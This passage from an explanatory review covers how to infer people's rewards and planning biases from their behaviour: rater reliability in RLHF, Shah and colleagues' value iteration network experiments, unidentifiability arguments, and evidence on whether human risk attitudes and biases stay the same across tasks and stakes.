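People who rate language models' answers also differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes several methods that give each rater their own β, and a newer one that lets β vary with the type of context. Estimating these values from known rewards requires knowing how much better one answer is than another.

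Payments can supply part of this information, as they did for the study-room slots. In the model of *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), each option brings a person a known payment and has an unknown cost to them. Paying £1 more for one option should raise the log-odds of choosing it by exactly β, whatever the options cost the person. The observer therefore needs to know only how the reward changed, not the whole reward. The paper's argument is theoretical and relies on people valuing the extra pound as they do in the model.

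Fitting one set of numbers to everyone saves effort but can mislead. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) shows how, using individual results from an experiment in which a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 probability points. Someone who finds attention easy may be accurate even for 5 points, and someone who finds it hard may be inaccurate even for 95, so neither responds much to the reward. When the model treated attention as equally hard for everyone, only another parameter could account for this lack of response, and the estimate of that parameter came out much larger.

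Other methods don't use known answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers raters' reliability from how they disagree. It estimates the true preference behind each comparison and each rater's reliability together, using each estimate to improve the other. This is inexpensive, but it can go wrong when most raters make the same mistake, because the few who avoid it will look unreliable.

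The Linda problem, which Horter and colleagues use as an example, shows how this could happen. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An algorithm that treated the majority answer as correct would give lower scores to the raters who answered correctly, but an observer who knew the answer would not.

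Horter and colleagues adjust β separately for each rating. They ask a language model how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and call this probability D. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Known answers are important here too, but mainly for calibrating the judge. For one of their two datasets, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types where the language model tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one, and reversed its verdicts for those types. They tested the method on questions with known answers and simulated raters, who by default preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers.

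Lowering β only gives a suspicious rating less weight. An observer who knew that a rater almost always gets questions like the Linda problem backwards could learn more by reversing those answers, but doing so requires a model of the mistake.

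## Learning a whole planner with a neural network

Most methods in the previous section started from a particular kind of mistake, such as a wrong belief about an engine's strength. But people have many biases, and nobody has a complete list. Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could manage without one. They trained a neural network on behaviour with known rewards, so that it would learn the entire planner, including any biases.

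### How a value iteration network plans

The simplest approach would be to train an ordinary network to take in a map and output a move. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) found in *Value Iteration Networks* that such networks learn the maps they train on but do poorly on new ones. They therefore built a planning procedure into the network. Doing poorly on new maps would be a serious flaw in calibration, where the target task is always new.

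The procedure is value iteration, a standard way to find the best policy by working backwards from the rewards. Suppose there are five squares in a row with a coin worth 1 on the last, and each step of delay reduces the coin's value by 10 per cent. In every round, each empty square gets 0.9 times the value of its best neighbour:

| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
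| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After four rounds, anyone who always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value will reach the coin. A planner that stopped after two rounds would be short-sighted, because square 2 would still have a value of 0 and a person on square 1 would have no reason to move.

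Each round of value iteration repeats the same small calculation at every square, using only nearby squares. Networks that recognise images work very similarly, with convolutional layers that apply one calculation across the whole image and max-pooling layers that keep the largest of several results. In a value iteration network, a convolutional layer calculates the value of each action, and a max-pooling layer keeps the highest value. Together, the two layers perform one round, and repeating them performs further rounds.

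The adjustable numbers in the convolutional layer, called weights, correspond to the chances that an action leads to each nearby square. They don't have to be accurate, so the network can learn to plan badly. If a move north succeeds 80 per cent of the time, weights that correspond to 95 per cent will make the network plan like an overconfident person. But an observer may not be able to read this bias off the weights. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights need not be probabilities or add up to one.

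### Training the planner, then the reward

Algorithm 1 in Shah and colleagues uses this network for the calibration procedure. In the first stage, the network receives a map with known rewards and outputs a probability for each action in each square. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions the person took more probable. It repeats this for thousands of maps and then freezes the weights.

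In the second stage, the map is new and the rewards are unknown. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward in every square and adjusts the guess, leaving the weights alone. If the person keeps heading for the top corner and the network predicts a move to the left, a higher reward in the corner will improve the match. The two stages are

θ̂ = the weights θ that minimise Σᵢ L(f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ),

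r̂ = the reward r that minimises L(f_θ̂(w, r), π),

where f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is a penalty that grows as the network gives lower probabilities to the person's actions.

Both stages use gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the penalty and then moves the numbers in the direction that reduces it. This works for rewards as well as weights because every step from the rewards to the actions is differentiable. Shah and colleagues compare the second stage to a method for studying image classifiers that holds the classifier fixed and adjusts an image until the classifier responds strongly to it.

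Algorithm 2 doesn't need known rewards. It first trains the planner network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting from an optimal planner is meant to stop the algorithm from inferring that the person pursues the opposite of their goals.

### Twelve simulated agents

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids. Each grid had walls and seven squares with non-zero rewards, which could be negative. An agent could stay still or move in four directions, but a move sometimes slipped sideways. There were six kinds of planner:

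- The optimal agent makes no mistakes.
- The naive discounter gives too much weight to immediate rewards and doesn't foresee this. It sets out for a large reward and stops at a small one on the way.
- The sophisticated discounter has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident agent overestimates the chance that its moves will go as intended, so it walks too close to penalties.
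- The underconfident agent underestimates this chance and makes needless detours.

Each agent also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, using its own distorted values.

For each of the twelve agents, the researchers used Algorithm 1 to infer the rewards behind 1,000 policies, given another 7,000 with known rewards. They then calculated the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. A score of 90 means a regret of 10 per cent of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward, so a high score doesn't show that the reward estimates for the other squares were accurate.

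For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on simulated optimal agents and then used it to infer rewards as if every agent were optimal. They did the same with simulated Boltzmann-rational agents. This made the comparison fair, because any weakness of the network affected every method.

### What learning the planner achieved

The table gives the scores, averaged over ten runs. The averages for the noisy and noiseless agents are calculated here from the published results for each agent.

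| Method | All twelve agents | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (optimal start) | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Network assuming optimality | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Joint training without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either of the common assumptions, that the agent is optimal or that it is Boltzmann-rational. The first worked badly for noisy agents, and the second worked less well for agents without noise. Algorithm 1 worked adequately for both kinds of agent.

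For the six agents without noise, however, Algorithm 1 did no better than assuming that the agents acted optimally. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent often still ends up at the best square, so the observer can find that square without understanding the bias.

The benefit varied greatly between agents. For the noisy naive discounter, Algorithm 1 scored 98.5, while the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 77.3. For the noisy overconfident agent, Algorithm 1 scored 79.2 and the Boltzmann network scored 84.1. The margin on each figure is 2.3, so that gap could be chance, but 7,000 examples of overconfidence gave Algorithm 1 no visible advantage. For the overconfident agent without noise, Algorithm 1 scored 82.1, and the network that assumed optimality scored 87.5.

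Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 1 beat Algorithm 2 by only 3.1 points on average, and the whole advantage came from the two noisy discounters. Across the other ten agents, Algorithm 2 averaged slightly higher, at 88.4 against 87.7.

This comparison favours Algorithm 2, because most of the simulated agents were close to optimal. Known rewards should matter more for someone who is far from optimal. An observer could also start with an optimal planner and then train it on tasks with known rewards, but the published comparison doesn't include this combination.

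Joint training without the optimal start earned about as much as a random reward would. We would expect this from the impossibility result, since the algorithm had no known rewards and nothing that made it favor sensible planners.

The paper's text gives Algorithm 2's score for the optimal agent as 86.2, but in the full table that score belongs to a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. Algorithm 2 itself, which trains both jointly, scored 88.5. The difference doesn't affect any of the main findings.

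### The cost of using a network

A value iteration network only approximates the planning it imitates. To measure how much this hurts performance, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an almost exact calculation of optimal planning and used it to infer the rewards. For the optimal agent, this calculation scored 98.1, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1.

The paper's abstract says that the loss from using a network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the planner. This fairly describes the results without noise. The exact planner averaged 95.8 for those six agents, although it was the wrong model for five of them. For the naive discounter, it scored 96.1, while Algorithm 1 scored 91.1 despite having learned from that agent's own behaviour.

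The exact planner did much worse on agents with noise, averaging 48.1 and scoring only 8.7 for the noisy agent with no other bias. It assumed an agent that hardly ever slips, so the inferred rewards probably had to explain slips as choices. Its average over all twelve agents was 71.9, far below Algorithm 1's. Since people do slip, the results with noise are more relevant to calibration with people.

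The table doesn't include the most useful comparison, which would be with an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. Shah acknowledged to Filan that someone who made this assumption would do better without a network. The 79.7 in the table therefore understates how well the usual assumption can work, and we don't know whether an exact planner would beat Algorithm 1.

The network was imprecise partly because it performed only ten rounds of value iteration, which Shah thought was probably too few to represent optimal planning exactly. He also recalled that the network had learned badly until he worked out suitable weights by hand, found that the design could not accommodate them, and added another layer.

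### Better predictions and worse rewards

With a real person, an observer can't compare the inferred reward with the true one. The obvious substitute is to check how well the inferred planner and reward together predict what the person does next. Shah and colleagues made this check by moving the walls and keeping the rewards where they were. For the optimal agent, the results were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Score of the inferred reward |
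|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6 |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9 |
| Exact optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1 |

An observer who chose among these three methods by how well they predict would pick the one with the useless reward and reject the one with the best reward.

The low percentages are partly due to ties. Several moves are often equally good, and the observer can't tell from the reward which one the agent will make. A flexible network may learn how the agent breaks ties, which would improve its predictions without improving its estimate of the reward. But the first row also shows that the problem from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem can arise in ordinary training, without anyone constructing a degenerate decomposition.

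### What the experiment did not test

The same simulated planner produced the behaviour in both the calibration tasks and the target tasks, so the fixed-planner assumption, which Shah and colleagues call very strong, was true by construction. Their scores therefore measure how well the method works when the assumption holds perfectly. Even then, Algorithm 1 lost about a tenth of the available reward.

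No people took part, and this much data would be hard to collect from a person. Each policy specifies an action for every open square, and at least 98 of the 196 squares in each grid were open, so the 7,000 policies contain at least 686,000 decisions. A person making one decision every second for eight hours a day would need more than three weeks to provide them.

The algorithms can also learn from observed routes instead of complete policies. Another way to reduce the burden would be to learn from many people what planners tend to be like, and then adapt the result to each new person. Shah and colleagues propose this for future work, and MIND MELD later did something similar for steering errors.

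The simulated biases were also simpler than many human ones. Filan pointed out that people often make mistakes because they misunderstand their situation. In these experiments, moves worked the same way on every map, so the network could learn a single distorted version of how moves work and use it everywhere. Shah agreed that this differs from misunderstanding a particular situation, for example by overlooking one wall.

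### Later assessments and successors

In a 2020 interview with Filan, Shah said he was "not at all convinced" that this method would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. He still thought a helpful AI would need to infer what people want. But he expected it to do this mostly in other ways, such as asking questions and checking its plans with the user, and to get much less than a fifth of its information from watching people do a task. He had also come to see the Boltzmann formula as a fairly reasonable model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one.

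Shah and colleagues predicted that their algorithms would improve as networks became better at planning, and such networks now exist. Wang and colleagues found that the original value iteration network never reached the goal in 35-by-35 mazes when the route took more than 60 steps. One reason is that it uses the same weights in every square, whether or not there is a wall nearby. Their version calculates separate weights for each square from the map and can be trained with 5,000 layers. It succeeded almost every time in 100-by-100 mazes, including on routes of up to 1,800 steps. However, they trained it on shortest paths, so their results don't show whether it can learn a particular person's way of planning badly.

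Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They reran the experiment from Shah and colleagues with the same twelve kinds of agent, using 5,000 policies for training and 2,000 for checking progress, and repeated it 30 times. Their network scored close to the maximum for every agent and matched or beat Algorithm 1 each time. The agents' behaviour must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed to find good rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 1 loses some of this information because it first approximates the planner and then works backwards through the approximation.

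Their network may have another advantage over Algorithm 1 because it trains on thousands of reward maps and can learn that only seven squares on each map matter. Algorithm 1 allows any reward in any square. This advantage could disappear if the target tasks had a different kind of reward.

The direct method can even learn from behaviour that doesn't attempt the task. In one simulation, a robot arm had to move an object to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward, where 1 means the object was at the goal the whole time. This took a lot of labelled data. With a more misleading set of demonstrations, the score was 0.78 when the network trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, and 0.02 when it trained on 80 tasks with 100 each. Programs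 generated all the demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers will need a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what is already known about human biases. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) takes this approach. It assumes that people use a known planning procedure but may stop it early, and it infers from their behaviour how long they ran it. It tests this method on mazes, language and chess, and reports that the inferred times were meaningful measures of human skill.

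Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, also decided in advance to look for biases in attention and estimated them from behaviour. They applied the method to real driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, but the drivers whose attention they estimated were artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning.

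## Whether a person plans the same way in the next task

Every method in the last two sections learns a planner in one set of tasks and relies on it in another. This is safe in a simulation, because the same program acts in both, but a student might be less consistent. Someone who always underestimates short writing jobs may judge a long paper well because they have more reason to be careful, or may misjudge it in a new way.

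### What the assumption says

Shah and colleagues make the fixed-planner assumption only for "sufficiently similar environments". They think it is reasonable to assume that people plan the same way in variations of one task. They expect different biases in different tasks, because people may have separate rules of thumb for each domain. For example, a student might estimate how long a train journey will take by remembering earlier ones, but estimate how long an essay will take by imagining that nothing goes wrong.

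Shah told Filan that he could not formally define planning "the same" way because of the loophole in the earlier proof, which lets a single planner behave differently in different tasks. The assumption therefore depends on a preference for simple planners. In the code, this meant using one neural network for every task, since neural networks tend to favour simple patterns. Shah added that we have to rely on simplicity somewhere anyway, because otherwise we could not rule out an invisible evil god who will turn off the sun tomorrow.

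### Grue emeralds

The evil god is an example of the problem of induction, which is how to justify predictions about the future from past observations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a version in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that fits calibration more closely. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Until then, every emerald examined is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

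The supervisor who sets short writing jobs has the same difficulty. The student's behavior on those jobs fits "the student procrastinates" and "the student procrastinates on jobs with prizes and does the reverse on everything else" equally well.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" be grue with the colours swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", so their definition of green would mention the date. His own solution was that we trust words like "green" because people have a long record of using them in predictions. "Impatient" and "overconfident" have a similar record as descriptions of how people plan.

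We can wait for the date and look at the emeralds, but waiting does not help with the late paper because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

### Counting the bits

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity cannot separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. We can also use their definitions to estimate how much calibration helps. The estimate below is an informal argument, not a published theorem.

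Suppose the true explanation is the planner p with the target reward R. Describing both takes about K(p) + K(R) bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, its probability before the observer looks at any behaviour. Without calibration, the number of extra bits k needed to describe the reversed pair (−p, −R) is close to 0, so the odds between the two explanations are nearly even.

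With calibration, −p makes the wrong predictions in the tasks with known rewards. A surviving rival has to copy p there and reverse it in the target world w\*:

- q(w, r) = p(w, r) in the calibration worlds;
- q(w\*, r) = p(w\*, −r) in the target world.

If we pair q with −R, then q(w\*, −R) = p(w\*, R), which is what the student did. This rival explanation takes about K(p) + K(R) + k bits to describe, where k is now the length of the instruction that says where to reverse. Its prior odds against the true explanation are 1 to 2ᵏ. With k = 10, the odds are 1 to 1,024, and watching the student for longer would not change them.

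The size of k depends on how the observer chose the calibration tasks. Suppose the observer shuffles twenty tasks and uses ten for calibration. A rival explanation that reverses exactly the other ten needs about 17 bits to specify which of the 184,756 possible divisions was used. But calibration tasks usually have something in common, such as being paid laboratory tasks. In a language with a short code for that feature, k might be 3 and the odds against the rival only 8 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's mixtures of degenerate explanations rely on a switch with a similarly short description.

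There are also many rivals. A 10-bit instruction can take 1,024 forms, and if each described a different way of switching planners, the rivals together would be as probable as the true explanation. Most of those forms would not describe a switch at all, but a rival can mislead an assistant without reversing the student's goals. It could just make the student twice as impatient in the target task.

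The most serious weakness of preferring simple planners is that people may not have them. If students plan differently when someone pays them, counting bits will favour the wrong answer.

### Biases that recur

Shah has argued that a bias differs from a preference because it recurs across tasks in which the person wants very different things. A student who underestimates time will be late with essays, dinners and tax returns, and one fact about how the student plans explains all three. An observer who attributed the lateness to the student's reward would have to assume a separate liking for each kind of lateness. Shah therefore suggests choosing the model of the planner that is likely to leave a simpler reward to infer in the next, unseen task.

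Suppose that describing the student's planner takes 500 bits and describing what the student wants in any one task takes 20. With the right planner, the next reward takes 20 bits. With the greedy planner, the reward has to be 1 for whatever the student does. A program that works out what the student does has to contain the 500-bit planner as well, so the next reward takes 520 bits. The indifferent planner can't be used for the next task unless someone has already written the student's policy into it. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish between the first two planners, because a single program covering ten tasks can store the 500 bits once and use them in all ten rewards. Either explanation then takes about 700 bits in total.

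A planner that is reversed in every task scores as well as the correct one on Shah's test, because −R is as simple as R. Shah suggested breaking the tie by assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks. Calibration would also break it. But the test doesn't rule out a planner that is reversed only in target tasks, because that planner also leaves a reward of 20 bits.

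Preferences can also recur across tasks. Someone who hates paperwork will put off both essays and tax returns, and an observer who treated every recurring pattern as a bias would mistake this dislike for one and plan to correct it. A bias that appears in only one kind of task would look like a preference. The test therefore works best if people's biases appear across many kinds of task, and experiments would have to show whether they do.

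### The same people in different tests of risk

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) measured attitudes to risk by giving the same 1,507 people six tasks with real money at stake. In one, people pumped up a simulated balloon that might burst. In another, the Columbia card task, they turned over cards that might bring a gain or a loss. The others included several kinds of choice between lotteries.

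Pedroni and colleagues called people risk seeking if they took more risks than someone who always maximises the average payoff. By this standard, nobody was risk seeking in the balloon task, but 79 per cent were in the card task. Only 13 per cent of people fell into the same category in all six tasks. When the researchers shuffled the results between people, which destroys any real consistency, the figure was still 9 per cent. People's order relative to one another also changed between tasks. The rank correlations, which would be 1 if the order never changed, ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

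The researchers also asked whether the same planner might produce different choices in different tasks. For three of the tasks they fitted prospect theory, a model with separate numbers for how people weigh probabilities, amounts and losses. The typical weight on losses relative to gains was 1.64 and 1.36 in two lottery tasks but 0.43 in the card task. Suppose an observer calibrates on the card task and then sees someone refuse an even chance of winning £15 or losing £10. Leaving the model's other numbers aside, a weight of 1.64 explains the refusal, because the £10 loss counts as £16.40. With the card task's weight of 0.43, the loss counts as only £4.30, and the observer would have to invent another reason for the refusal, such as a moral objection to gambling.

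These results are worrying for calibration, but part of the inconsistency may come from the measure. Someone might pick at random between a safe and a risky lottery in each of ten pairs. This person will look risk seeking if the safe lottery pays more on average in eight of the pairs, and cautious if the risky one does, despite choosing the same way in both cases. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that the relation between cognitive abilities and apparent taste for risk varied greatly between behavioural tasks, and traced this to how the tasks arrange the choices.

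Low correlations between tasks are also ambiguous, because if everybody had the same planner, people would differ only by chance and the correlation would be zero. The swing from 0 to 79 per cent is harder to dismiss for this reason, since it describes people's overall behaviour rather than the differences between them.

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) gives a more hopeful result. It compared 39 measures, including questionnaires and reports of risky habits, and found a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor of intelligence. In 109 people tested again after six months, the factor had a reliability of 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*. The factor also accounted for 61 per cent of the variance that the statistical model could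 explain, not 61 per cent of all the differences between people. This study is not independent of the other one, because both use the same data, according to the University of Basel.

Calibration needs behavioural tasks, in which an experimenter can set the reward, but the stable part of risk preference shows up elsewhere. Ralph Hertwig, who worked on both papers, told the German science news service idw that the general factor rests on self-reports and on how often people take real risks. He said it seemed clear that the behavioural tasks do not measure risk preference across situations.

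*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Behavioural measures had an average correlation of 0.20 with each other, and of about 0.1 or less with other types of measure. Their average reliability was 0.25, compared with 0.61 for questions about people's willingness to take risks. By the usual formula, two measures with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate above 0.25 even if they measure exactly the same thing, so a correlation of 0.20 is weaker evidence than it seems that they measure different things. But unreliability is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In the meta-analyses, it explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, and when Pedroni and colleagues corrected for measurement error,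 their results barely changed. Whatever the cause, low reliability is a problem for an observer who hopes to learn one person's planner from a short task.

The amount of noise in people's choices, which β describes, seems to carry over better. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* compared the same young people across several learning tasks. Noise parameters carried over considerably, though in two of three pairs of tasks they did so less than they would for a perfectly consistent learner. Most other parameters carried over poorly. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* reports a correlation of 0.47 between two tasks in how consistently people responded to good outcomes, but no significant correlation for bad outcomes. An observer therefore has some reason to expect a fitted β to be roughly right in the next task, and less reason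 to expect the same of a detailed list of biases.

### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

Calibration prizes are usually small, but the decisions an observer cares about may have high stakes. If people stop making mistakes when the stakes are high enough, an observer using a planner fitted to small prizes will infer errors where there are none.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the students' typical monthly income. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated here from the published regressions.

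| Task | Standard bonus | Bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Medical or accident risk, given as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| The same, given as counts with a picture | 25% | 33% |
| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about drinking age in a bar | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and each extra point in that number raised their estimates by about half a point with either bonus. People tried harder for the larger bonus, spending 39 per cent longer on each question. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers to predict the results, and the researchers expected much larger gains.

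This is good evidence that some biases survive a large change in stakes, and evidence against carrying β from small prizes to large ones. If we count each answer in the bar task as right or wrong, 59 per cent correct is log-odds of 0.36. If the larger bonus mattered even ten times as much to the students, the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β would put them at 97 per cent, but they reached 62 per cent. An observer who carried β over would conclude that the students valued a month's income only 1.3 times as much as 130 shillings. The error rate stayed nearly constant, so β per shilling must have fallen steeply.

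The wording of the problem affected students' answers far more than the size of the bonus. The card and bar tasks have the same logic, and the same students did both. At the standard bonus, the share of correct answers was 40 percentage points higher in the bar task than in the card task. Multiplying the bonus by 100 raised the share by 3 points in the bar task and did not raise it in the card task. A supervisor who calibrated on abstract puzzles would have a poor model of how the same student would enforce the drinking age.

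The experiment is a limited test of the fixed-planner assumption. Each student saw only one size of bonus, so the results show that the average stayed the same, but not that each person did. The questions also took minutes and had right answers, whereas Enke and colleagues point out that behaviour in strategic games and in tasks that depend on preferences often changes dramatically with higher stakes.

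### A fixed rule for spending effort

According to resource rationality, people decide how hard to think by weighing the likely benefit against the time and effort that thinking takes. Their errors can then change from task to task while this rule stays the same, so perhaps the observer should assume that the rule is constant rather than the errors. Callaway and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to planning in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*.

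Suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of getting a question wrong, each minute of thought halves that chance, and a minute of thought is as unpleasant as losing 10p. For a £1 prize, the first minute is worth 25p and the second 12.5p. A third would be worth about 6p, so the student stops after two minutes and gets 12.5 per cent of such questions wrong. For a £100 prize, the student thinks for eight minutes, and the error rate drops to 0.2 per cent. An observer who had seen only £1 questions would expect far too many mistakes on £100 questions.

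To learn the rule, the observer would have to vary the prizes and the difficulty separately and record how long the student thinks. If every prize is £1, a student who thinks slowly but doesn't mind thinking could make as many mistakes as one who thinks fast but hates it. Only the slow thinker would improve greatly with a little more encouragement.

The results from Nairobi count against the simplest version of this theory. Enke and colleagues cite a model in which irrelevant numbers sway people because they make rational use of limited time. Under this model, larger incentives should weaken the effect, and they reject the model based on their data. A defender could answer that extra thought is useless to someone who is looking at a problem the wrong way. There is some support for this in the data, since an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy.

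But one percentage point was worth about 65 shillings at the larger bonus, given that the experimenters paid for one of two questions chosen at random. A student who earned the typical monthly income in 160 hours would make little more than 1 shilling a minute. If the extra minute caused the improvement, the students should have kept thinking for much longer, yet nobody used all of the 100 minutes available. They may have found thinking extremely unpleasant, or they may have seen no need for more of it. On average, they rated their confidence in the card and bar answers at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. A realistic rule would therefore have to include people's beliefs about the value of further thought, true or false, and calibration would have to measure those beliefs too.

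Armstrong and Mindermann more broadly doubt the approach of explaining biases as the best use of limited resources in the environments where people evolved. They think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Checks a researcher can run

A researcher can test whether a planner fitted on some tasks applies to others by withholding some of the known rewards and inferring them with the planner. Ghosal and colleagues did this within one kind of task. A harder test would withhold all the rewards for another kind of task. For example, the supervisor could fit the student's planner on short writing jobs with £5 prizes, then use it to infer what the student was pursuing in jobs with £50 prizes, in much longer jobs, and in jobs that involve no writing. Comparing the inferred goals with the prizes offered would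 show whether the planner still works after each change.

The results can also indicate how much to trust an inference about the target. In the study-room example, the student preferred the morning slot as long as the pull towards the default was below 1. Suppose the supervisor measures this pull in four kinds of booking with known payments and gets 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is about 0.6, which supports the morning. But if the pull in the target is like another draw from the same bell curve as these four, there is about an 11 per cent chance that it exceeds 1 and the student prefers the afternoon. An assistant could reasonably book the morning slot and ask before making the booking permanent.

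Some of that spread may be noise, so the supervisor should repeat at least one kind of booking on another day. If the pull differs as much between two days as between two kinds of booking, the supervisor has no evidence that the kind of booking matters. The VoxEU article *risk attitudes are context specific* gives related advice to economists who need to allow for risk attitudes. They should measure these attitudes with a procedure as close as possible to the decision they are studying, and ideally use at least two procedures to see how much the answer depends on the choice of procedure.

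A check can fail because the planner changed or because the assumed reward was wrong. If the student misses more deadlines when the prizes are £50, the cause may be nerves, which count as a change in the planner. Or the student may have started to care about impressing a supervisor who pays so much, in which case the assumed reward was wrong.

If the student's planner passes checks on unpaid tasks with an obvious goal, such as catching a train, as well as on paid laboratory tasks, a rival planner needs a longer description. It can no longer be described as one that matches the student's planner on paid laboratory tasks and differs everywhere else. But the supervisor already knows the reward in every held-out task, and doesn't know it in the target task. A student who plans differently only on projects whose goals nobody else can see would pass every check.

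## Solving for the reward once the planner is fitted

Even if the student passes every check and plans the same way in the target task, the observer still has to infer a reward from the student's behaviour. Many rewards will usually fit that behaviour, even when the observer knows the planner exactly, and an observer whose model of the planner is slightly wrong may choose a bad one.

### Differences that do no harm

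Some of the rewards that fit express the same preferences. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an optimal person behaves identically in every environment if we add the same number to the reward of every state, or multiply all the rewards by the same positive number. They call this representational unidentifiability and argue that an observer should ignore it. If the observer knows β, a Boltzmann-rational person's choices also reveal the scale of the rewards, because such a person picks the better option more often when the difference in reward is larger.

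Two rewards can also differ in when they pay out. Potential shaping changes a reward R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the present state, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount for one step of delay, and the potential Φ gives each state any number we like.

For example, suppose two students are each writing a ten-page paper. Neither discounts the future, and the effort of writing each page subtracts 0.5 from their reward. The first student wants only the finished paper, which is worth 10. The second student's reward is the first's plus the change in Φ, where Φ is the number of pages written so far and falls to zero when the student submits or gives up. Apart from effort, the second student gains 1 from every page, gains nothing from submitting, and loses 1 for each page already written if they give up.

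| What the student does | Wants the finished paper | Likes writing pages, hates wasting them |
|---|---|---|
| Writes ten pages and submits | −5 + 10 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Writes four pages and gives up | −2 + 0 = −2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

The two rewards always give the same total, because the potential gained along the way is lost at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition rule. It doesn't change a Boltzmann-rational person's choices either, since it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. An assistant that discounts the future as the student does could therefore use either reward.

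### Ambiguity that more environments remove

Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen the person in too few situations. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability and illustrate it with a maze in which someone always takes the shortest path to square x. The person may want only x, or they may also like square y a little and pass through it when that adds no extra steps. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the person goes to y when it is four steps away and x is eleven, they must like y. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 20 per cent, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

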